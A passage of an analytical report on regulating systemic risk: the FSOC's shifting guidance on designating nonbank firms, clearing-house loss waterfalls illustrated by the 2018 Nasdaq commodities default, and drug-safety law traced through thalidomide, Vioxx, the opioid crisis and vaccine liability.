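
### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

The Council's guidance has since changed with the party in the White House. In 2019 the Council adopted much of the judge's reasoning, promising to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely a company was to fall into distress. It also promised to deal with risky activities first, and to designate a company only if that proved inadequate. In 2023, under President Biden, it removed all three commitments.

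On March 25, 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose bringing them back. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the Council would first monitor markets for risky products and practices. When it found one, it would ask the responsible regulator for a written response with a timetable. If the response was inadequate, the Council could publish a recommendation, which the regulator could reject. The Council would consider an individual company only after these steps.

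The company would then get an "off-ramp". At the end of the preliminary evaluation, the Council would list steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the danger, and would expect them to do so within 180 days. If they did, the Council would not need to designate the company. This makes sense given that GE Capital shrank after it was designated, and could have spared itself and the Fed some trouble by shrinking earlier. But a company will take the off-ramp only if it believes it would otherwise be designated, and Prudential's experience gives it reason to doubt that.

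The proposal's cost-benefit test is less demanding than critics feared in 2019. The Council would quantify the costs and benefits it can reasonably estimate, using ranges where appropriate, and assess the rest qualitatively. This is feasible, although a company's lawyers could challenge every number.

Two other changes would make designation harder. The Council would have to foresee potential "severe damage" to the wider economy, whereas the current framework refers to conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The Council would also count obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as possible threats to financial stability. Slow growth can threaten stability by making debts harder to repay, but almost any safeguard slows growth somewhat, so a company could argue that supervising it was a greater risk than leaving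 it unsupervised.

The Council had not adopted the proposal by early December, so the 2023 guidance still applies. In July it heard a summary of the public comments and said it would keep working on the text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At its September 29 meeting it approved a budget and some minutes but did not vote on the proposal, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

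The inspectors general of the financial agencies set out to assess the 2023 guidance, but CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (July 2026) reached no conclusion about its quality because the Council was about to change it. The auditors found that the committee responsible for designations had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. The Council explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees were watching for risks. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the charter.

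That period covers most of the time the 2019 guidance was in force and the first eight months of its replacement. The Council selected no companies under either, which suggests that its members' willingness to designate matters at least as much as the wording of the guidance.

### Regulating firms or regulating activities

Those who would rather regulate activities than individual firms object that designation is unfair, because a designated insurer has to pay for extra supervision while a rival sells the same policy without it. They add that the Fed, which is used to regulating banks, is likely to impose rules that do not suit an insurer or a fund manager. In the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Council should look at risks across markets "rather than single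 out individual firms". The Investment Company Institute represents investment funds, whose managers the Council could designate. Its *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) welcomed the proposal as more transparent and better tailored.

Their argument is strongest for risks that many firms share. Money market funds take investors' cash, buy short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time, usually at a dollar a share. In 2008 one large fund admitted that its assets were worth less than a dollar a share, and investors pulled their money out of other funds as well. Designating one fund would have done little about a weakness common to them all. Kress and colleagues, who want to keep designation, accept that activity rules handle this kind of problem better. Crockett thought shared risks of this kind caused most of the costly crises.

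But the same example shows how weak the Council's power over activities is, because it cannot write such rules itself. In 2012 it proposed three possible reforms of money market funds, after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, had declined to act. The Commission adopted weaker reforms of its own in 2014. By 2019 the Council had not used the power again. Kress and colleagues warn that the Council would become "a glorified think tank" without designation.

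The main argument for assessing a whole firm is that its danger comes from how its activities combine. AIG's swaps and its securities lending sat in different subsidiaries, and someone writing a rule for either one could have considered it manageable. When AIG's customers began to doubt the company as a whole, they ran on both businesses at once. Similarly, a firm that sells insurance against a company's default and also owns that company's bonds will lose on both if that company defaults. Seeing these combined risks requires looking at the entire firm, but state insurance regulators mostly look at whether each insurance subsidiary can pay its policyholders.

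Activity rules are also easier to avoid. Firms can structure short-term borrowing in many ways, so when a regulator restricts one form, they can switch to another. A designated firm, by contrast, stays under supervision whatever it sells. Designation also helps after a failure. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the authorities take over a failing non-bank, wipe out its shareholders and turn its creditors' claims into shares, but this is much more likely to succeed if the firm already has a living will and enough long-term debt.

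Kress and colleagues also think that dangerous firms are easier to identify than dangerous activities, but their evidence for this is thinner. They cite a statistical measure that ranks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the ten riskiest financial firms when applied to data from 2006 and 2007. Economists devised the measure after the crisis, when they already knew which firms had failed.

On the whole, supporters of designation have the stronger argument, because they want both designation and activity rules, and the case for activity rules gives no reason to weaken designation. The 2026 proposal would keep designation as a last resort, but the Council has to be able to use it in time. AIG needed its rescue about a year after the collateral demands began. Under the proposal, the off-ramp alone could take half that long, and it would start only after the Council had consulted other regulators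 and end before the Council began its detailed examination.

Congress may write the order of steps into law. In February 2026 the House passed, by voice vote, a bill that would give non-banks more protection against designation (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The Council would have to consider other tools, including talks with the company, before designating it, according to *FSOC Improvement Act* (2026), a letter supporting the bill from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The bill went to the Senate. If it becomes law, a future Council will not be able to remove that requirement by rewriting its guidance.

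## Clearing houses that manage risk for a whole market

AIG's customers had to worry about its survival because each had a contract directly with it. A clearing house removes most of that worry by making a separate contract with each side of a trade. When two firms agree on a derivative, a contract whose value depends on something like an interest rate or the price of electricity, the clearing house replaces their contract with two of its own, buying from the seller and selling to the buyer. Regulators therefore call it a central counterparty, or CCP. If one firm goes bankrupt, the clearing house still pays the other.

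A clearing house also shortens chains of debt. Suppose bank A owes bank B €10 million on a derivative, and B owes bank C €10 million on an identical one. With a clearing house, B's two positions cancel out, A owes the clearing house €10 million, and the clearing house owes C the same amount. The clearing house's gains and losses match as long as every member pays, so its main risk is that a member defaults.

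Clearing houses coped well when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) reports that one in London had 66,390 of Lehman's interest rate swaps, with a face value of $9 trillion. The clearing house unwound them using about a third of the collateral Lehman had supplied, and neither it nor its other members lost anything. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 (2009), a group of large economies, agreed that all standardised derivatives should go through clearing houses, including those firms had been trading privately. The rule might not have applied to AIG, since many of its swaps covered unusual packages of mortgage debt.

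Many clearing houses belong to groups that run exchanges for profit. This means the G20 gave private companies the job of managing a risk that arises between other firms. A clearing house is better placed to do this than any single bank because it knows every member's position in the contracts it clears, though not what the member holds elsewhere. Firms in the Bank of England's exercise misjudged one another because each knew only its own plans.

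### The order of losses

Members settle their gains and losses in cash every day. Each leaves collateral, or margin, with the clearing house to cover what it might lose between its last payment and the sale of its positions. Members also pay into a shared default fund in proportion to their exposures.

Suppose a member goes bankrupt and closing its positions costs €180 million. EU law fixes the order in which the clearing house draws on the available money.

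| Layer | Size (€ million) | Loss still to cover (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's margin | 100 | 80 |
| The defaulter's share of the default fund | 20 | 60 |
| The clearing house's own capital | 10 | 50 |
| The other members' contributions | 50 | 0 |

The clearing house may not use the other members' margin to cover the loss. If the loss had been only €125 million, the clearing house would have lost €5 million and the other members nothing. A loss of €180 million empties the fund, and the surviving members have to refill it, much as American reactor operators must all contribute after a serious accident at one plant.

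EU law sets minimum sizes for these layers. Margin must cover at least 99 percent of the movements in a member's exposure over a suitable period. The default fund must withstand the failure of the largest member, or of the second and third largest if their combined exposure is greater. According to the consultancy Oxera (2018), the fund and the clearing house's own resources must together cover the failure of the two members to which it is most exposed. The clearing house must put at least 25 percent of its own minimum capital at risk. That capital requirement mainly reflects its running costs and business risks, so its stake does not automatically grow with the positions it clears.

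The clearing house must test the fund against "extreme but plausible" market conditions, according to the legal text published by ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority. It writes these scenarios itself, but must include the most volatile periods its markets have been through. In the example, one default used up the fund and the clearing house's own capital, a total of €80 million that should have covered two defaults. Either the clearing house broke the rule or events were worse than anything it had considered plausible.

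The law sets how safe a clearing house must be, and the clearing house uses its own models to calculate how much money that requires. ESMA drafts the detailed standards, and the national supervisor approves the models and reviews the clearing house at least once a year. Officials calculate bank surcharges themselves.

### The Nasdaq default of 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that electricity prices in Germany and the Nordic countries would converge. He was the only private individual among the 166 members of the commodities market at Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish company in the Nasdaq group. On September 10, 2018, weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed the two prices apart. Nasdaq Clearing demanded more margin the same day. Aas could not pay it in full, and the company declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning.

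Nasdaq invited four members to bid for Aas's positions in a closed auction. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million, and the other members' default fund, which held €166 million, covered the remaining €107 million. Each member had to pay in about 68 percent of its previous contribution. They had two business days to do so or face default themselves, according to *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default* (Buli, 2021).

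Nasdaq called the price movement a ["Black Swan"](Nasdaq Clearing) event, 17 times the normal daily change.

Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) partly supports this. The gap between the two prices widened by €5.56 in a day. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the margin model covered changes of up to about €4. But the movement was only about 40 percent larger than the model allowed for, and BIS points to other weaknesses. Nasdaq had halved the margin on Aas's German and Nordic positions because it assumed the two prices would keep moving together. It also charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market, where his positions would be expensive to sell. Lehman's portfolio was far larger, but it was fairly balanced and was in an even larger market.

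### What the supervisor found

Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by the Swedish financial supervisor, fined Nasdaq SEK 300 million. Nasdaq set a minimum capital requirement for each category of member, regardless of the size of a member's positions, and did not limit those positions. It checked members' finances once a year, from their annual reports. It also required "suitable" organisation and "sufficient" competence without explaining either term.

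Finansinspektionen also objected to how Nasdaq had handled the default. Nasdaq had entered into new contracts that roughly mirrored Aas's positions, which the auction had not sold. It held both sets until June 2019, although its own procedures allowed two to four days for closing most such positions. Nasdaq argued that the two sets offset each other perfectly. The supervisor disagreed, because the contracts had different terms and paid out at different times. Meanwhile, Nasdaq had told its members that the portfolio was "closed out".

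Nasdaq made a separate mistake in 2015, when it failed to convert a currency in its margin calculations. As a result, it collected about €50 million too little on one day in November 2018. Some news reports linked this error to the default, but Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established a connection.

The case also raises doubts about the supervisor's reviews, which had not stopped Nasdaq from letting a private individual build up positions without a limit. Nasdaq told the appeal court, Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), that Finansinspektionen had accepted its membership rules in 2014, 2015 and 2018. Finansinspektionen replied that it does not reach a final verdict on compliance in its yearly reviews. The court upheld the findings that Nasdaq had breached the rules but cut the fine to SEK 250 million, and Sweden's highest administrative court declined to hear a further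 appeal in 2023.

Nasdaq maintained that the default ["showed that our system worked"], as Buli reported.

The argument has some merit because the market stayed open, every member paid on time and further layers of funds were not used. The members' final losses were also much less than €107 million. Nasdaq put them at SEK 250–350 million (roughly €24–33 million), after it had paid members around €20 million.

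The company nevertheless raised margins at once and added SEK 200 million of its own capital, nearly three times the SEK 70 million it had previously put at risk in commodities. Nasdaq Clearing's *Stress Margin Add-on* (2019) announced higher margins for members with large potential losses in a crisis, which moved part of that risk from the other members back to the account holder. Nasdaq stopped accepting private individuals later that year. Finansinspektionen's *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) found further deficiencies in the margin calculations and the size of the default fund, but the supervisor closed the case because Nasdaq had a plan to fix them. Nasdaq has since sold its Nordic power futures business to the exchange group Euronext, whose clearing house has taken over the open positions, according to Euronext's *Power derivatives*.

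### How much of its own capital a clearing house should risk

Nasdaq's capital covered only 6 percent of the loss that Aas could not pay. Other members, who had not set his margin, covered the rest. A clearing house earns fees from trading, and low margins attract traders, so one with little of its own capital at risk may have too little reason to set margins high enough. BIS notes that some observers suspect competition influences margins, though it could not say why Nasdaq had required so little margin from Aas.

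A larger stake would improve a clearing house's incentives more than its ability to absorb losses. Nasdaq Clearing had 67 employees and a turnover of SEK 563 million in 2019, less than half of what the default cost. It was what Shavell calls judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay in full for the losses it might cause, so it had to rely on other members' money.

The EU now requires clearing houses to provide a second layer of their own capital. ESMA's *Final Report* explains how to calculate its size from factors such as the clearing house's complexity and the incentives of those with a stake in it. Eurex's *Default Waterfall* describes the arrangements at a large German clearing house, where the second layer absorbs losses at the same stage as the other members' contributions. If the clearing house in the example added another €10 million that shared losses in proportion with the members'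 €50 million, it would bear €8.3 million of the last €50 million of the loss and the members would bear €41.7 million.

The Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) proposed a second layer for Britain, set at a flat 25 percent of minimum capital. In a response carried by Mondo Visione, European clearing houses objected that the first layer already gives them enough reason to manage risk well, and asked the Bank to follow the EU's approach if it went ahead. The World Federation of Exchanges (2025), which also represents clearing houses, had concerns about the second layer but supported phasing it in over two years.

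The clearing houses' argument overlooks their incentives once the first layer of their capital is used up. In the original example, the clearing house loses €10 million whether the total loss is €130 million or €180 million, so its capital gives it no reason to prevent the larger loss. With the second layer, it pays a sixth of every additional euro lost. Fines also give clearing houses a reason to limit losses, and Nasdaq's was more than three times the capital it lost in the default. But a supervisor must prove a breach before imposing a fine, which took years in Nasdaq's case.

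There is also a case for keeping the members' share large. Members choose what risks to bring to the clearing house, and if they stand to share a loss, they have a reason to bid well for a defaulter's positions. A second layer of the size proposed would leave most of that incentive in place. According to *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans as final rules* (Wraight, 2026), the Bank's near-final rules nevertheless lower the second layer and give clearing houses until April 1, 2028, to comply. The final rules are due in 2027.

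### Concentrated risk and failing clearing houses

Central clearing makes one member's failure less likely to bring down the others, but it creates a company whose failure would hurt them all. Quartz's *On the anniversary of Lehman's collapse, a stunning trader default in Norway* called clearing houses "truly too big to fail". The members who would have to cover a large loss include many big banks, and a crisis severe enough to bankrupt one of them would probably weaken the others just when they had to cover the loss.

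Clearing houses have seldom failed. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three cases in 50 years, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. The Hong Kong clearing house closed for four days before the government rescued it with HK$1 billion. In April 2025, American trade announcements shook markets and the daily payments that British clearing houses demanded rose by 149 percent. Members met them, according to a letter from the governor of the Bank of England. This is encouraging evidence that members can find cash quickly, but it didn't test whether they could absorb the failure of a large bank. The three earlier failures happened before the G20 made clearing compulsory, when a clearing house's collapse would have affected a smaller part of the financial system.

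If the usual layers run out, a clearing house can first use whatever else its rules provide. Nasdaq's members, for instance, had promised further payments for losses beyond the funds. If that is not enough, a public authority can take control. Under the EU's regulation on the recovery and resolution of clearing houses, the authority can wipe out shareholders' stakes, cancel contracts and reduce payments to members whose positions have gained in value. It can also demand cash from members, up to twice their default fund contributions, and public money is a last resort. If the loss in the example had been €230 million, leaving €50 million uncovered, the authority could have demanded up to €100 million from the surviving members.

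*Imperfect balance*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, reported that clearing houses' potential levies were unnerving some members. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, complained that the Bank of England's draft rules did not clearly define an "emergency" or limit a clearing house's powers in one, so members could face liabilities they had not anticipated. The complaint is reasonable, because a bank cannot prepare for a bill of unknown size. But if members' liabilities are limited, somebody else must bear any further loss, as the government did in Hong Kong.

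## Drug companies' duties before and after approval

The Council had to show that MetLife's distress could do serious damage before it could put the company under federal supervision, and it lost in court because its evidence fell short. Drug law instead puts the burden of proof on the company, which may not sell a drug until a regulator accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and works.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

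A 1938 US law required manufacturers to submit safety test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. According to an FDA history of drug trials, the law did not specify which tests were needed, but officials could block a drug or delay it by asking for more data. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

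In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more, as Global Health NOW recounts. She was still asking when doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Merrell had already given the drug to American doctors to try out, and about 20,000 Americans took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The FDA found only 17 resulting cases of birth defects in the United States.

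Hamburg's *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone* fairly credits Kelsey's vigilance with sparing the country from thalidomide, but a less stubborn official could have let the 60-day review period run out. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed this weakness by requiring the FDA to approve each drug explicitly. They also gave the agency more control over trials, required patients' informed consent and made companies report serious side effects after approval.

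The best-known part of the law requires "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug works. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But the requirement was badly needed, because companies with no duty to prove that their drugs worked had been selling many that did not. By 1984, an FDA review of drugs the agency had cleared between 1938 and 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

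### How a drug gets approved

A new drug goes through roughly these stages in the United States.

| Stage | What the company does | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals | Has 30 days to stop the first human trial |
| Phase 1 | Gives it to perhaps 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose | Can halt the trial |
| Phase 2 | Tests it on up to several hundred patients for signs of benefit | Advises on the design of the next trials |
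| Phase 3 | Compares it with a placebo or another drug, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients | Can halt the trials |
| Application | Submits its results, manufacturing details and proposed label | Analyses the data, inspects factories and trial sites, and decides |

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went through this process in the 1990s. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers because they block an enzyme that protects the stomach lining. Vioxx had little effect on that enzyme. By the time Merck applied for approval in November 1998, about 5,000 patients had taken the drug in trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks. The FDA approved it six months later.

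Merck designed and paid for the trials and chose what to compare its drug with. The FDA decided what counted as enough evidence and whether the benefits justified the risks. The agency had the data on individual patients, so its statisticians could repeat the company's analysis. Merck's employees had no say in the final decision, whereas aircraft makers certify part of their own designs.

Europe divides the work similarly. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the company's evidence, and the European Commission formally grants the authorisation. The EU's new pharmaceutical legislation will shorten this assessment from 210 to 180 days and reduce the number of EMA committees for human medicines from five to two, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026).

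Even an honest company and a careful regulator will miss rare side effects. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of those who take it, the chance that a trial with *n* patients on the drug includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 patients, the chances are as follows.

| How often the side effect occurs | Chance of at least one case in the trial | Expected cases among a million users |
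|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10 |

Investigators may also see a single case without recognising it as a side effect. A much larger trial would reveal more side effects, but it would cost more and keep a useful drug from patients for longer. Regulators therefore approve drugs knowing that they will learn of some harms only after approval, from the patients who take them.

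### Duties after the drug goes on sale

A company selling a drug in the United States has 15 days to tell the FDA about any serious side effect that is not on the label. In the EU the limit is 15 days for all serious suspected side effects and 90 days for others. The company must also send regular reviews of all its safety data, more often in the first years of sale.

EU law requires each company to appoint a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" (the monitoring of drugs' side effects), who must live and work in the EU and be available to the authorities at all times. The company also needs a risk management plan, which lists the drug's known and suspected dangers and the groups, such as pregnant women, on whom data are missing. The plan sets out how the company will investigate or reduce each of these dangers and gaps in the data. This duty is management-based, but the regulator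 reviews the plan before approving the drug and can demand changes.

Regulators can also require studies after approval. The FDA sometimes lets a company sell a drug early because of a promising sign, such as shrinking tumours, on the condition that the company later runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of the 104 had missed a planned completion date. A company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry, since the drug could be withdrawn if the trial fails. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval.

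Side-effect reports work well for unusual injuries, like those thalidomide caused, but poorly for common illnesses. A doctor who sees an unusual injury looks for a cause. But if a 65-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, few doctors will suspect the painkiller, because many people of that age have heart attacks anyway. Finding such a side effect requires comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

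### Vioxx

Merck made such a comparison in a trial called VIGOR, with about 8,000 patients who had rheumatoid arthritis. Half took a high dose of Vioxx and half took naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. The published article reported only 17 of the 20. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group to test this, but naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin does.

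The FDA had these results in mid-2000, but the label carried no warning until April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck. At the time, the agency could not order a label change. It could threaten to withdraw approval, but withdrawal would have taken the drug away from everyone, including patients it helped.

Vioxx was withdrawn because of a trial that Merck ran to test whether the drug could prevent colon polyps. Merck gave 1,287 people with a history of polyps a daily dose and another 1,299 a placebo, for a planned three years. Among those on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per hundred patients a year, so Vioxx caused about one extra event for every 140 people who took it for a year. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug in September 2004, after some 20 million Americans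 had used it.

The FDA safety officer David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because they applied relative risks from a few trials to millions of users, many of whom took the drug for shorter periods or at different doses. But even a much smaller number would be a public health disaster, and nobody had noticed the harm from individual side-effect reports.

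Merck won most of the lawsuits that reached trial, because it is hard to prove that a particular heart attack would not have happened anyway. But in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest, or about $35,000 to $55,000 for each case of heart disease in Graham's estimate. It paid another $950 million in 2011 to resolve government claims about its marketing. Merck could afford both payments, as Vioxx alone had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003.

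In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and follow-up studies when it learns of a serious risk. The law also required the agency to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for unexpected harms, so that it would no longer depend on a company happening to run the right trial. But the law capped fines at $10 million for a continuing violation, less than two days of Vioxx sales in 2003.

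The same law let the FDA require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, a programme to control how doctors and patients use a dangerous drug. Thalidomide, which turned out to help patients with leprosy and a blood cancer, is now sold in the United States under such a programme. Only registered doctors and pharmacies may supply it, and women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. A programme like this makes sense when the regulator knows exactly which patients are in danger and what will protect them.

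### Opioids and the limits of judging one drug at a time

Opioid painkillers are addictive, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. The FDA approved Purdue Pharma's OxyContin in 1995 with a label stating that the tablet's slow release of the drug "is believed to reduce the abuse liability". No study had shown this, and users soon found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. The FDA removed the statement in 2001.

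Better evidence on the label would have helped, but the approval review would still have missed much of the danger. The FDA mainly asked whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks for a patient who took it as directed. The damage depended on how many prescriptions doctors wrote, how many tablets ended up with other people and what addicted users took when the tablets ran out. None of this would show up in a short trial on patients with pain. More than 800,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2023, including deaths from heroin and illegal fentanyl.

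Changing one product could move the harm elsewhere. In 2010 Purdue introduced an OxyContin tablet that was harder to crush. The economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula later found that heroin deaths rose most in states where people had misused OxyContin most, which suggests that many users switched to heroin. The FDA has since considered a drug's wider effects. In 2017 it asked the maker of Opana ER, another opioid, to withdraw the drug because people were injecting it, which had contributed to outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C.

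From 2012 the FDA also required the makers of long-acting opioids to run a joint safety programme. It consisted mainly of training that the companies paid for but doctors did not have to attend. Heyward and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that, after about five years, little more than a quarter of the 320,000 doctors it was meant to reach had completed the course. Neither the FDA nor the companies could tell whether the programme had made prescribing safer. The health department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2020.

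Making such a programme compulsory is not always enough. Doctors had to enrol before they could prescribe certain fast-acting fentanyl products, which can kill patients without opioid tolerance. A 2019 study in *JAMA* estimated that 35 to 55 percent of the patients who received them lacked this tolerance. The programme recorded doctors' and patients' signatures but did little to check whether each prescription was safe. The manufacturers ran the programme and reported on how well it worked, even though stricter control would have cut their sales.

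### Who was watching the pills

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), not the FDA, controls where opioids go after they leave the factory. It limits how much manufacturers may produce and licenses the wholesalers that supply pharmacies. Since the 1970s, wholesalers have had to maintain a system for spotting suspicious orders, meaning those of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and to report them to the DEA. An appeals court confirmed in 2017 that they must then either refuse to ship the order or investigate and clear up the suspicion.

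The rule gave no numbers, so each wholesaler decided which orders were unusual, even though it earned money on all of them. In Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people, one pharmacy received almost nine million opioid pills in two years. A wholesaler could not see what its competitors were sending to the same pharmacy. The DEA could, because every wholesaler reported its shipments to the agency, but it shared little of this information until Congress required it to in 2018. About two decades too late, the country's three largest wholesalers agreed in a settlement to pool their data through an independent clearinghouse. This is a simple remedy for the problem that the Bank of England found among financial firms.

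The DEA did no better at controlling the total supply. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had let production of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, rise by more than 400 percent between 2002 and 2013 while overdose deaths climbed. The agency relied partly on what manufacturers told it. HHS OIG's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2026) describes how Purdue marketed its opioids to hundreds of doctors whom it had good reason to suspect. Purdue then cited those doctors' prescriptions when asking the DEA for permission to make more, and misled the agency about how well its safeguards worked.

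So each regulator handled part of the problem, and none was responsible for the whole. Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026) reported that the judge at Purdue's sentencing in April 2026 told victims "your government failed you". The government's failure does not excuse the company, since officials could hardly act on evidence that Purdue had falsified. But the DEA should have noticed pharmacies like the one in Kermit from its own shipment data.

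### What the opioid companies have paid

Over the past decade, drugmakers, wholesalers, pharmacies and others have agreed to pay American governments more than $50 billion, according to *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case over* (Richer, 2026). The three big wholesalers account for up to $21 billion of this. Companies are still reaching new agreements. *Walmart settles Justice Department lawsuit over unlawfully dispensing opioids* (CBS News, 2026) reported one in August, and CVS settled in October without admitting wrongdoing. The grocery chain Albertsons has agreed to pay $773 million, though the deal was not yet final when *Texas part of $773M opioid settlement with Albertsons* (Davidson, 2026) described it.

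Fifty billion dollars is a large sum for the companies, but researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the cost of opioid addiction and overdoses at about $1 trillion for 2017 alone, most of it the value of lost lives and lost quality of life. The companies did not cause all of that harm, and courts have disagreed about how much of it they should answer for. Many governments argued that the companies had created a public nuisance, an old legal claim for harm to a whole community. Governments using this claim don't have to prove which company's pills injured which person, but the highest courts of Oklahoma and Ohio rejected it in cases against a drugmaker and pharmacies, respectively.

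Purdue could not have paid its share anyway. According to the Supreme Court's 2024 account, Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion, or roughly 75 percent of the company's assets, out of it over about a decade as lawsuits loomed. Shavell's model takes a firm's assets as given, but owners can make a firm judgment-proof by withdrawing its assets. The Court rejected a first settlement because it would have shielded the Sacklers from future lawsuits without the consent of everyone they had harmed.

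A second settlement, worth $7.4 billion, took effect on May 1, 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026), most of the money will arrive in the first three years, starting with more than $1.5 billion from the Sacklers and about $900 million from Purdue. The settlement bars the family from selling opioids in the United States. Purdue's business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which may not market opioids and has an independent monitor.

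Purdue's criminal penalty is much smaller in practice than on paper. The company received a fine of $3.544 billion and had to forfeit another $2 billion, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture would be offset by what governments receive through the bankruptcy. The Justice Department expects to collect only the remaining $225 million, according to KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026). The government had good reason to accept this, because every dollar it took would have come from other creditors, mainly states and towns.

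People who became addicted or lost relatives get the smallest part. Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* puts their share at up to $865 million, about 12 percent of the total. Colliander (2026) reports in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* that some 40 percent of individual claims had been rejected by May, and that in October the bankruptcy judge was still fighting to get Richard Sackler's mansion sold for the victims' benefit.

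The governments may use some of the settlement money to replace what they already spend on addiction. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Washington, D.C., should spend its share on existing programmes, which would free tax money for other uses. If it does, the settlement will partly repay taxpayers for past costs, which is defensible, but will fund little new treatment.

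### Why vaccine makers answer for less

Opioid companies' liability came late and covered little of the harm. With childhood vaccines, Congress worried that liability would drive companies out of the market. In the 1980s parents sued over brain damage that they attributed to a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, though later research found no good evidence that it was the cause. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), lawsuits rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year, and two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

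Shavell argues for liability on the assumption that a firm that pays for the harm it causes also collects the benefits through its prices. A vaccine maker does not collect all the benefits, because a vaccinated child also protects other children, whose parents pay the company nothing for that protection. If the company also had to pay for every injury, it might stop making a vaccine that was well worth having.

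Under a 1986 law, people with a vaccine injury must apply to a public fund before they can sue. They do not need to show that anyone was careless, and the fund presumes that the vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear soon after vaccination. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease prevented, pays for the awards, which have exceeded $5 billion since 1988. Someone who rejects the fund's decision can still sue over a badly made batch or, in limited circumstances, an inadequate warning, but *Bruesewitz* ruled out claims that the company should have designed a safer vaccine.

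Two of the justices objected that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs. The tax gives them no incentive either, because it is the same for a safe vaccine as for a riskier one, unlike the insurance premium in Shavell's model. But the FDA still has to approve every vaccine and can withdraw it, and in the 1990s American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, even though makers faced much less risk from lawsuits by then. On balance the arrangement seems reasonable for products that the state urges nearly everyone to take, provided the fund pays claimants. That is not guaranteed, since by 2025 a separate programme for emergency products had compensated only a few dozen of the more than 10,000 people who filed claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

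### The duty to warn of shortages

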